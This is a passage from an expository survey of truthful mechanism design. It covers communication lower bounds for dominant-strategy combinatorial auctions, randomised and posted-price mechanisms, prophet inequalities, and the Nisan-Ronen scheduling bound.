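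This remedy fails when there are two such groups of 100 items and the values add up. If Alice names both splits honestly, Bob can give her the worse half of each group, for a total of $2. If she lies about the second group, he can give her the better half of the first, worth $4. Bob does not know which halves she prefers, but a dominant strategy must be best even if he guesses correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues proved that every dominant-strategy truthful mechanism that finds the best allocation here needs exponentially more communication than a merely truthful one. The gap cannot be larger, because any protocol can be made simultaneous with at most an exponential increase in communication, and the two notions of truthfulness coincide for simultaneous protocols.

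Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, found the same exponential gap in two auctions that researchers had considered easy. One sells m identical items to bidders with diminishing returns. Two bidders can find the best division by binary search, in about 20 steps for a million items, and VCG payments make this truthful.

Suppose there are ten items. Alice values all ten at $100, and she values four of them at either $60 or $50. If Bob wins the other six, his VCG price is $40 in the first case and $50 in the second. If Alice's opening message is the same in both cases, she can make Bob pay $50 if he opens honestly and $40 if he opens with some other message that also wins him the six items. To rule this out, her opening message must reveal what the four items are worth to her. The same argument applies to nearly every other division,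 so her first message has to contain almost her whole valuation, which takes millions of bits for a million items.

In the other auction, bidders have gross substitutes valuations, and exact welfare maximisation in dominant strategies takes exponential communication even with two bidders. VCG achieves it with polynomial communication under ordinary truthfulness. This gap is consistent with Dobzinski's conversion of two-bidder mechanisms into simultaneous protocols, because the conversion needs a richer class of valuations, such as XOS. The conversion fails with three bidders even for general valuations, and Dobzinski and colleagues give an example in which dominant strategies require exponentially more communication than ordinary truthfulness.

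These results concern exact optimisation. For identical items with diminishing returns, a dominant-strategy truthful mechanism can get arbitrarily close to the optimum with few value queries. For general valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues proved that no deterministic dominant-strategy truthful mechanism with polynomial communication achieves a ratio of m^(1−ε), for any constant ε > 0. Protocols that don't have to be truthful achieve about √m.

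The proof first shows that no simultaneous protocol achieves such a ratio, and then that a good dominant-strategy truthful mechanism would yield one. The second step has to use the approximation ratio, because some dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms need two rounds to keep communication low. Suppose Alice can win only items from the first half of the catalogue and Bob only items from the second. In the first round, each names two items that the other may choose from, and in the second, each picks the better of the two offered. Neither can threaten the other, because both offers are fixed before either bidder learns anything. The two rounds take about log m bits, while a simultaneous protocol needs about m log m, since the bidders must rank their items without knowing which two will be offered. However, this mechanism has a poor ratio because most items go unsold.

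Dobzinski and colleagues left open how well such mechanisms can do for gross substitutes bidders.

### Lower bounds for every communication budget

Qiu answered that question in October 2026 with one proof that covers three classes of valuations. The proof applies to deterministic dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms that use at most 2^γ bits, where γ is between log m and m. It also assumes that honest bidders never make a loss and that the mechanism never pays bidders. The table omits constant factors.

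| Valuations | Lower bound with 2^γ bits | Lower bound with polynomial communication | Best known mechanism with polynomial communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | (m/γ)^(1/7) | (m/log m)^(1/7) | about √m |
| XOS | (m/γ)^(1/5) | (m/log m)^(1/5) | about √m |
| General | m/γ | m/log m | m/log m |

For a million items and polynomial communication, the three bounds are roughly 5, 9 and 50,000. The first also holds for submodular bidders and the second for subadditive ones, since these classes are larger. These figures omit constant factors, which are small. The proof for gross substitutes rules out ratios up to (m/γ)^(1/7)/800, which exceeds 1 only when there are more than 10^20 items. The result therefore describes how the ratio grows but gives no limit for auctions of realistic size.

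### Hidden bundles

The difficulty for simultaneous protocols is that bidders cannot recognise which bundles are important. Suppose there are 50 groups of 50 bidders. Each group has 10,000 private items, which only its own members value, and all the groups share a pool of 10,000 more. Each group also has a list of 2^100 bundles, each containing 10,000 items from the group's private items and the pool. For each bundle, one randomly chosen member of the group values it at $10,000, and the others do not want it.

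Exactly one bundle on each list consists of only the group's private items. The referee knows which items are private, but the bidders do not, so they cannot tell which bundle this is. Any two of the other bundles share a pool item, even if they belong to different groups, so at most one of them can go to a bidder who wants it.

The best allocation gives each group's private items to the right member and satisfies 50 bidders. To find that member with certainty, the referee would need to know how everybody values all 2^100 bundles. Short messages almost never contain anything useful about the special bundle, so the referee can do little better than guess. A guess is right in about one group out of 50, so only a few bidders get what they want.

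The size of the groups determines the lower bound, because a guess among k members is right with probability 1/k. With general valuations, the groups can have about m/γ members, ignoring constants. Gross substitutes and XOS bidders also value parts of a bundle, so the bundles on a list must overlap very little. Otherwise, a bidder's value for one bundle would reveal something about the others. This requires larger pools and limits the groups to (m/γ)^(1/5) members with XOS valuations. For gross substitutes, Qiu uses a family of valuations that Maria-Florina Balcan and Nicholas Harvey constructed in 2011, which reduces the exponent to 1/7.

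### How threats force bidders to reveal information early

The rest of the proof converts a good dominant-strategy truthful mechanism into a simultaneous protocol that would solve this auction. For gross substitutes and XOS bidders, Qiu adds one more item that is valuable enough to affect each bidder's incentives but contributes little to total welfare.

Suppose Alice's opening message depends on her valuation, but Bob sends the same one whether he values the jewel at very little or at $800 million. Bob can then compete fiercely for the jewel unless Alice opens with X, the honest opening for a valuation under which all the items together are worth at most $3 million to her, but the jewel is still worth far more to her than to her rivals.

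Suppose Alice actually values the jewel at $10 million, and her honest opening is Y. If she is honest, Bob acts as though the jewel were worth $800 million to him, and any mechanism with a good ratio must give it to him. Alice then gains nothing, because the mechanism never pays bidders. If she instead opens with X and keeps up the lie, the mechanism must give her the jewel to achieve a good ratio. A bidder who really had the valuation she is pretending to have would never make a loss, so she pays at most $3 million and gains at least $7 million by lying.

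To prevent this, Bob's opening message must depend on how much he values the jewel. The same is true of every bidder except Alice. If we raise such a bidder's value for the jewel in tiny steps, their opening message must change at some step. So each of these bidders has two almost identical valuations with different opening messages.

This makes a second threat possible. Suppose a bidder, Carol, has one of these two valuations, and the other bidders could hurt her after her honest opening message but treat her normally after the alternative one. She would then prefer to pretend to have the other valuation, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. A dominant-strategy truthful mechanism must therefore guarantee Carol nearly the profit she would get under normal play, whatever the others do after their opening messages. The referee can work out these guarantees from the opening messages alone,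 and allocate each group's private items at random, favouring members with large guarantees.

The guarantees must be large enough to identify the right member. With the general valuations that Dobzinski and colleagues used, a bidder gets either a full bundle or nothing, so any positive profit is enough, but an XOS or gross substitutes bidder might be guaranteed only a small part of a bundle. Qiu therefore has each bidder double their value for a few randomly chosen bundles on the list. A short opening message is very unlikely to rule out that the special bundle is one of them.

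Suppose Carol values her group's special bundle at $100 and gets it under normal play. If she valued it at $200, she would probably send the same opening message. By then acting as if her value were $100, she could get the bundle for at most $100 and gain at least $100. Playing truthfully must earn her at least as much, and because of the second threat, this profit is guaranteed. The referee therefore sees a large guarantee for Carol and can find the right member in many groups. This contradicts the lower bound for simultaneous protocols unless the opening messages are extremely long.

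A mechanism might also begin with questions that reveal nothing useful, such as whether any bidder's values are in the trillions. Qiu therefore allows values up to about 2^(2^(m−1)), each of which can be described in about m bits. A mechanism that uses at most 2^(m/2) bits of communication cannot cover this whole range, so there is always some scale on which no bidder has yet revealed anything.

Proofs of this kind cannot raise the lower bound to √m for subadditive bidders, because a simultaneous protocol achieves a ratio of about m^(1/3) for them.

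### What the bounds leave open

For general valuations, the bound of m/γ is tight up to a constant factor, because the chunk mechanism of Qiu and Weinberg matches it. This mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful and maximal-in-range, needs only value queries and runs in polynomial time. Qiu points out that requiring any one of these four properties leads to a proven limit that essentially matches the mechanism. When none of them is required, nobody has proved that deterministic truthful mechanisms must do worse than the √m that ordinary protocols achieve. A deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication that beat m/log m would therefore have to allow threats, make payments to bidders or let honest bidders lose money.

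The bound for gross substitutes measures how much is lost by protecting honest bidders against rivals who act against their own interests. It does not limit truthful mechanisms in the ordinary sense, since VCG finds the exact optimum for these bidders with polynomial communication.

Randomised mechanisms also escape these bounds. Rubinstein and Singla's mechanism achieves a ratio of log log m for XOS bidders, which include all gross substitutes and submodular bidders, and it is dominant-strategy truthful however its coins land. Randomisation therefore provably helps for these classes when mechanisms must withstand threats. The same is true for general valuations, where a randomised mechanism achieves √m. No one has proved such a gap between randomised and deterministic mechanisms under ordinary truthfulness. Qiu's argument requires a mechanism that does well on every input, for example by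 always giving Alice the jewel when she values it far more than her rivals do. But a random mixture can have a good average ratio on every input even if each mechanism in it fails badly on some inputs.

### Two bidders

The hard auctions need many bidders. With only two, selling everything as a single lot already achieves a ratio of 2. Qiu therefore studied the two-bidder case, using weighted matroid-rank valuations, a subclass of gross substitutes. Each item has a weight, only some sets of items can be used together, and the bidder values a bundle at the total weight of the heaviest usable set in it. Any part of a usable set must also be usable, and if one usable set is larger than another, it must contain an item that can be added to the smaller set while keeping that set usable. For example, a traveller who can use at most one hotel room per night has such a valuation.

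VCG finds the optimum for two such bidders, but Qiu proved that no dominant-strategy truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee 99.99% of that optimum. Unlike the bounds for many bidders, this one covers random choices among deterministic mechanisms, though it makes the same assumptions about losses and payments.

In the hard auctions, Alice's valuation contains one hidden bit for each of exponentially many ways to partition the items. Bob's valuation singles out one partition, and Alice's bit for that partition determines which bidder should get a certain group of items. Each bidder also has a special item whose price the other can raise. If Alice's opening message varies, Bob can use her special item to threaten her, unless his opening message reveals how much he values that item. Alice could then threaten Bob, unless her opening message reveals the bit that matters.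 She does not know which partition Bob has singled out, so she must reveal almost all her bits at once. Qiu reports that GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, largely generated this proof from the corresponding result for simultaneous protocols. That result is that simultaneous protocols cannot achieve a ratio below 16/15, about 1.07, for two unweighted matroid-rank bidders. Qiu also gives a simultaneous protocol for these bidders with a ratio of 1.30.

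For two submodular bidders, Qiu found a randomised dominant-strategy truthful mechanism with a ratio of 1.618. Nobody had previously shown that even an ordinary truthful mechanism with polynomial communication could beat 2 for these bidders. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Give each item to Alice with probability 38.2%, to Bob with probability 38.2%, and put it up for auction otherwise.
2. Ask both bidders how much each auctioned item would add, on its own, to what they already hold.
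3. For each auctioned item, give the bidder with the higher answer the right to buy it at the other's answer.
4. Let the bidders buy whichever of these items they like.

A bidder's answers cannot change their own prices, and answering honestly lets them buy every item that could be profitable. Neither bidder's purchases affect what the other can buy, so threats are useless.

The mechanism needs the random gifts because the auction alone can do very badly. Suppose there are 100 items. Alice wants only one item, no matter which, and values it at $1.01, while Bob values every item at $1. In the auction alone, Alice outbids Bob for all 100 items and buys just one, so the welfare is $1.01, while the optimum is $100.01. With the gifts, Alice almost certainly has an item before the auction begins, so the others have no further value to her. Bob gets about 38 items as gifts and the 24 auctioned items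 at a price of zero, so the welfare is about $63.

Qiu left open whether any truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can achieve an approximation ratio better than 2 for two XOS bidders. The same question is open for deterministic truthful mechanisms with two submodular bidders.

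## Whether the remaining gap lies in the problem or in the proofs

The gap between the best truthful mechanism and the best ordinary algorithm may exist because the best truthful ratio so far is already optimal and only the proof is missing, or it may reflect the methods that designers have tried. These explanations are easy to confuse because either would lead us to expect years without a better mechanism or a matching lower bound.

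In 2016 Dobzinski wrote that there had been reasons to believe log m was the correct ratio, and to blame the missing proof on the usual inability to prove lower bounds for efficient truthful mechanisms. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but his own mechanism showed that it was wrong. The same question, whether the best known ratio is optimal or a better mechanism exists, is now open for deterministic mechanisms, where that ratio is near √m, and for randomised ones, where it is log log m for XOS bidders.

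### The case for a real gap: deterministic mechanisms

Ron and colleagues report that researchers generally expect that stronger impossibility results are the more important thing still missing. They also call it plausible that VCG-based mechanisms are the best deterministic truthful ones. Dobzinski conjectured in 2016 that deterministic mechanisms gain little from demand queries. He had already proved that they cannot do much better than a √m approximation with value queries alone.

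The history gives these conjectures some support. The √m mechanism for subadditive bidders dates from 2005, and Rubinstein and Singla note that it remained the best deterministic one for nearly two decades, until Qiu and Weinberg improved it slightly. Over the same period, the best approximation ratio of randomised mechanisms for XOS bidders improved from √m to (log log m)².

A deterministic seller cannot simply copy the randomised mechanisms. Suppose the seller always learns prices from the bidders whose names begin with A to M and sells only to the rest. If only the first group wants the items, the welfare is zero. A random division protects against this because no set of valuations is bad for every division.

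But none of this is strong evidence. The logarithmic barrier for subadditive bidders also lasted a long time, from 2007 to 2020. The lower bound near √m covers only maximal-in-range mechanisms, just as the old arguments for log m each covered one way of designing or analysing a mechanism. Qiu's bounds for dominant-strategy mechanisms cover many more designs, but they can be large even where ordinary truthfulness requires no loss of welfare, as with gross substitutes bidders.

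Assadi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that no lower bound ruled out a constant ratio, even for deterministic mechanisms with subadditive bidders, and this is still true.

### The case for a constant: prices from known distributions

There is more reason to doubt that the current ratio for randomised mechanisms is optimal. Assadi and Singla wrote in 2019 that they did not believe their ratio of (log log m)³ was the best possible, and two later papers have lowered it for XOS bidders. It remains open whether a universally truthful mechanism can achieve a constant ratio.

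The main grounds for hope come from a related problem in which the seller knows the probability distribution of each bidder's valuation, the valuations are independent, and the goal is high welfare on average. Researchers call results for this problem prophet inequalities because they compare the seller with a prophet who sees all the valuations in advance.

Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier showed in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* that, for XOS bidders, fixed item prices achieve half of the prophet's average welfare. The seller sets each item's price at half its average contribution to the best allocation. Suppose an item contributes $10 on average, so its price is $5, and it sells 70% of the time. Sales bring in $3.50 on average. The other 30% of the time, the item was available to everyone, and the bidder who should have had it could have gained $5 on average by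 buying it, which adds $1.50. The total is $5, whatever the probability of sale.

An arriving bidder does not know who should have the item, since that depends on people who have not arrived yet. The proof therefore draws hypothetical valuations for everyone else from the same distributions, and the bidder aims for the bundle they would get in the best allocation for that hypothetical auction. Whether an item is still available depends only on the real bidders who came earlier, who are independent of the hypothetical ones, so the proof can multiply the 30% by the $5.

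The factor of 2 comes from having to decide about each bidder in turn, and it would remain even if every bidder were honest. Suppose the first bidder values an item at $1, and the second values it at $100 with probability 1% and at nothing otherwise. Selling to the first bidder gives a welfare of $1, and waiting for the second gives $1 on average. A prophet, who knows both values in advance, averages $1.99. The ratio approaches 2 as the second bidder's high value becomes rarer and proportionally larger.

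Subadditive bidders are harder. Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier (2020), in *An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, found item prices that lose a factor of O(log log m) even when the seller knows the distributions of the bidders' valuations. In 2023 José Correa and Andrés Cristi proved that a constant ratio of 6 is possible, but their method assigns items using random scores instead of item prices. *Prophet Inequalities for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (2023), a survey of this work, notes that the proof shows only that suitable scores exist, and describes a constant-ratio mechanism with posted prices as a future goal.

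Chawla and Dang's version of the scores is easy to explain. Suppose Frank competes with a rival for a bundle that he values at $100. Both draw scores for its items from the same distribution, and whoever has the higher score on an item wins it. Frank's values for the part he wins and the part he loses add up to at least $100, because his valuation is subadditive. By symmetry, the part he wins is worth at least $50 to him on average. A standard theorem about two-player games then gives one distribution of scores that does about as well against any rival, after correcting for how high each side's scores are.

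The algorithm has no payments that would give Frank a reason to report truthfully. Chawla and Dang also prove that, for some subadditive valuations, constructing good scores takes exponentially many value and demand queries. The OpenAI model GPT-6.2 Astra proposed their score construction and proved this limit. Other recent efficient algorithms have ratios as low as 4, but they also rely on scores.

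Item prices are therefore known to achieve a constant for XOS bidders but not for subadditive ones.

### What a known distribution gives the seller

For XOS bidders, a seller who knows the distributions can use item prices and lose only a factor of 2. A seller in the worst case lacks that information, so this result does not show that item prices lose only a factor of 2 there, or that the rest of the loss comes from learning the prices truthfully.

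By Yao's minimax principle, the best average ratio that a randomised mechanism can guarantee for all valuations equals the best ratio that a deterministic mechanism can achieve against the hardest probability distribution over entire auctions, if its designer knows that distribution. A constant ratio for every known distribution would therefore imply a constant ratio in the worst case. The theorem for XOS bidders is not enough to show this, because it covers only independent valuations and the bidders' valuations may be correlated.

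Correlation between bidders' values can make fixed prices much worse. Suppose there are 100 items, each worth 100r to a different bidder, and a rival who arrives first values every item at r. The scale r is $1, $100, $10,000 or $1 million, and each scale is 100 times less likely than the one before, so all four contribute equally to the average optimum. The price must lie between r and 100r. Below r, the rival buys everything and the welfare is 1% of the optimum, and above 100r, nobody buys. Any given price is right for only one scale, so a seller who knows the distribution but asks the bidders nothing gets only about a quarter of the average optimum. With more scales, the share is smaller.

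In this example the seller can learn r by asking one owner, who then wins nothing, and this loses 1% of the welfare. The loss is small because one number determines all the prices. In general each item needs its own price, which is why the best mechanisms divide the bidders into about log log m groups.

A mechanism can also learn prices with little loss of welfare when there are many similar bidders. Fotakis and colleagues define a competitive market as one in which removing a random half of the bidders hardly lowers the optimum. Their mechanism computes supporting prices from one random half and offers them to the other half. It is universally truthful and has a constant approximation ratio without the seller knowing any distributions. They measure liquid welfare, which caps each bidder's value at their budget and equals ordinary welfare if the budgets are large enough.

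Access to samples from the distributions is another intermediate case. The prices of Feldman, Gravin and Lucier are hard to learn from samples because they are based on averages, which can depend on rare events. If an item contributes $1 in most auctions and $1 million in one out of 10,000, its average contribution is about $101, but in 20 samples it will almost certainly contribute $1 every time. Rubinstein and Singla's mechanism avoids this problem by tracking how often an item sells instead of its average contribution.

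With samples, we can also separate the difficulty of learning from the risk that bidders lie. Suppose the seller has one sample per bidder, which nobody can misreport. For XOS bidders, Chawla and Dang's algorithm, which does not need to be truthful, achieves a ratio of 10.4 with this information. Rubinstein and Singla's truthful mechanism still loses a factor of log log m. That mechanism learns only from the samples, so lying cannot explain the loss.

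The loss comes from a shortage of data. The mechanism has only one sample per bidder, so it has to divide the bidders among its rounds of learning, and prices learned from a small group of bidders suit only a group of the same size.

Nobody has proved that a truthful mechanism must exclude the bidders whose answers it uses to set prices. In a second-price auction for one item, every bidder's report helps set the price for the others, and any of them can still win. Qiu's mechanism for two submodular bidders similarly uses each bidder's answers to set the other's prices. Extending this idea to many bidders might show that log log m is another limit of the methods used so far rather than of the problem.

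### A barrier that turned out to be real

Truthful scheduling is a precedent for the opposite outcome. Nisan and Ronen studied it in the 1999 work that founded this field. There are n machines and a list of tasks, and each machine's owner privately knows how long the machine would take to do each task. A mechanism assigns the tasks and pays the owners, who each want to maximise their payment minus the time their machine spends working. The goal is to minimise the makespan, the time when the last machine finishes.

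VCG is truthful here too, and it gives each task to the machine that does it fastest. Suppose there are ten machines and ten tasks, and every task takes 60 minutes on the first machine and 61 on any other. VCG gives all ten tasks to the first machine, which takes 600 minutes, although the machines could finish in 61 minutes by taking one task each. VCG's approximation ratio for n machines is n, and Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could do better.

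For 100 machines, the best lower bound was 2 in 1999, 2.61 in 2007 and 3 in 2020, then rose to about 11 later that year. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023), in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, proved the bound of n for all deterministic truthful mechanisms. Until then, researchers had matching bounds of n only for restricted families of mechanisms, much as they now have bounds near √m for maximal-in-range auctions.

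Their proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. If everything else stays the same, truthfulness implies that each of the two machines has a threshold and gets the task if its time is below it. In the simplest case, one machine's threshold is c times the other's time, so the other's threshold is 1/c times the first one's time. The multipliers c and 1/c always add up to at least 2. If every pair among ten machines shares a task, the multipliers for the 45 pairs add up to at least 90, so some machine has nine multipliers that add up to at least 9.

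We can call this machine the hub. Suppose each of the other nine machines needs one hour for the task it shares with the hub, and the hub's times are just below its thresholds. The tasks shared by other pairs take no time on one of their two machines, so they can be ignored. If the hub gets all nine of its shared tasks, it works for about nine hours. Adding a one-hour task that only the hub can do brings this to about ten. If the other machines did the shared tasks instead, all the work would be finished in an hour, so the ratio is about 10.

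The difficult step is to show that the hub still gets all nine tasks when its times for all of them rise together, because a mechanism can make the threshold for one task depend on the others. Christodoulou and his co-authors prove that if every pair shares very many tasks, some choice of nine tasks has this property.

Randomisation helps with scheduling, but only by a factor of about 2. If a randomised mechanism splits every shared task evenly on average, the hub works for 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 hours, or (n + 1)/2 hours with n machines. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, and Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved by different methods that no mechanism can do better, even if it is truthful only in expectation. Truthfulness therefore limits how much a mechanism can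 gain by considering all the tasks together to identify the hub.

For more than twenty years before that, the best lower bound for randomised scheduling was below 2, and Anastasiadis and colleagues write that the main hope was for a constant ratio, or at least one that grows more slowly than n. The lower bounds for randomised mechanisms in auctions are also small constants, and they may be small only because no one has found the right proof.

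### Why the scheduling proof does not carry over to auctions

The scheduling proof does not involve computation or communication. *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020), which proved the bound of about 11, points out that this bound holds for truthful mechanisms even with unlimited running time. Algorithms that need not be truthful have a ratio of 1 with unlimited time and 2 in polynomial time, so the loss comes from truthfulness alone.

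The difficulty arises because VCG payments give every owner a reason to help minimise the total work, but the makespan depends only on the machine that finishes last. The difficulty also depends on how much private information the owners have. If each machine's speed is the only private information, a truthful mechanism with unlimited computation can find the exact optimum, and a polynomial-time one can get arbitrarily close.

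In an auction, VCG payments do not conflict with the goal, so an argument that uses only truthfulness cannot give a lower bound above 1. By contrast, when the thresholds in the scheduling proof have c = 1, each task goes to the faster of its two machines, as under VCG. This always minimises the total work, but it can be terrible for the makespan.

A lower bound for auctions has to show that no truthful mechanism with limited communication can find prices that work nearly as well as VCG's. The proofs for two and three bidders do this for small constant ratios. The scheduling proof has no such step, so it does not show how to extend these results to many bidders.
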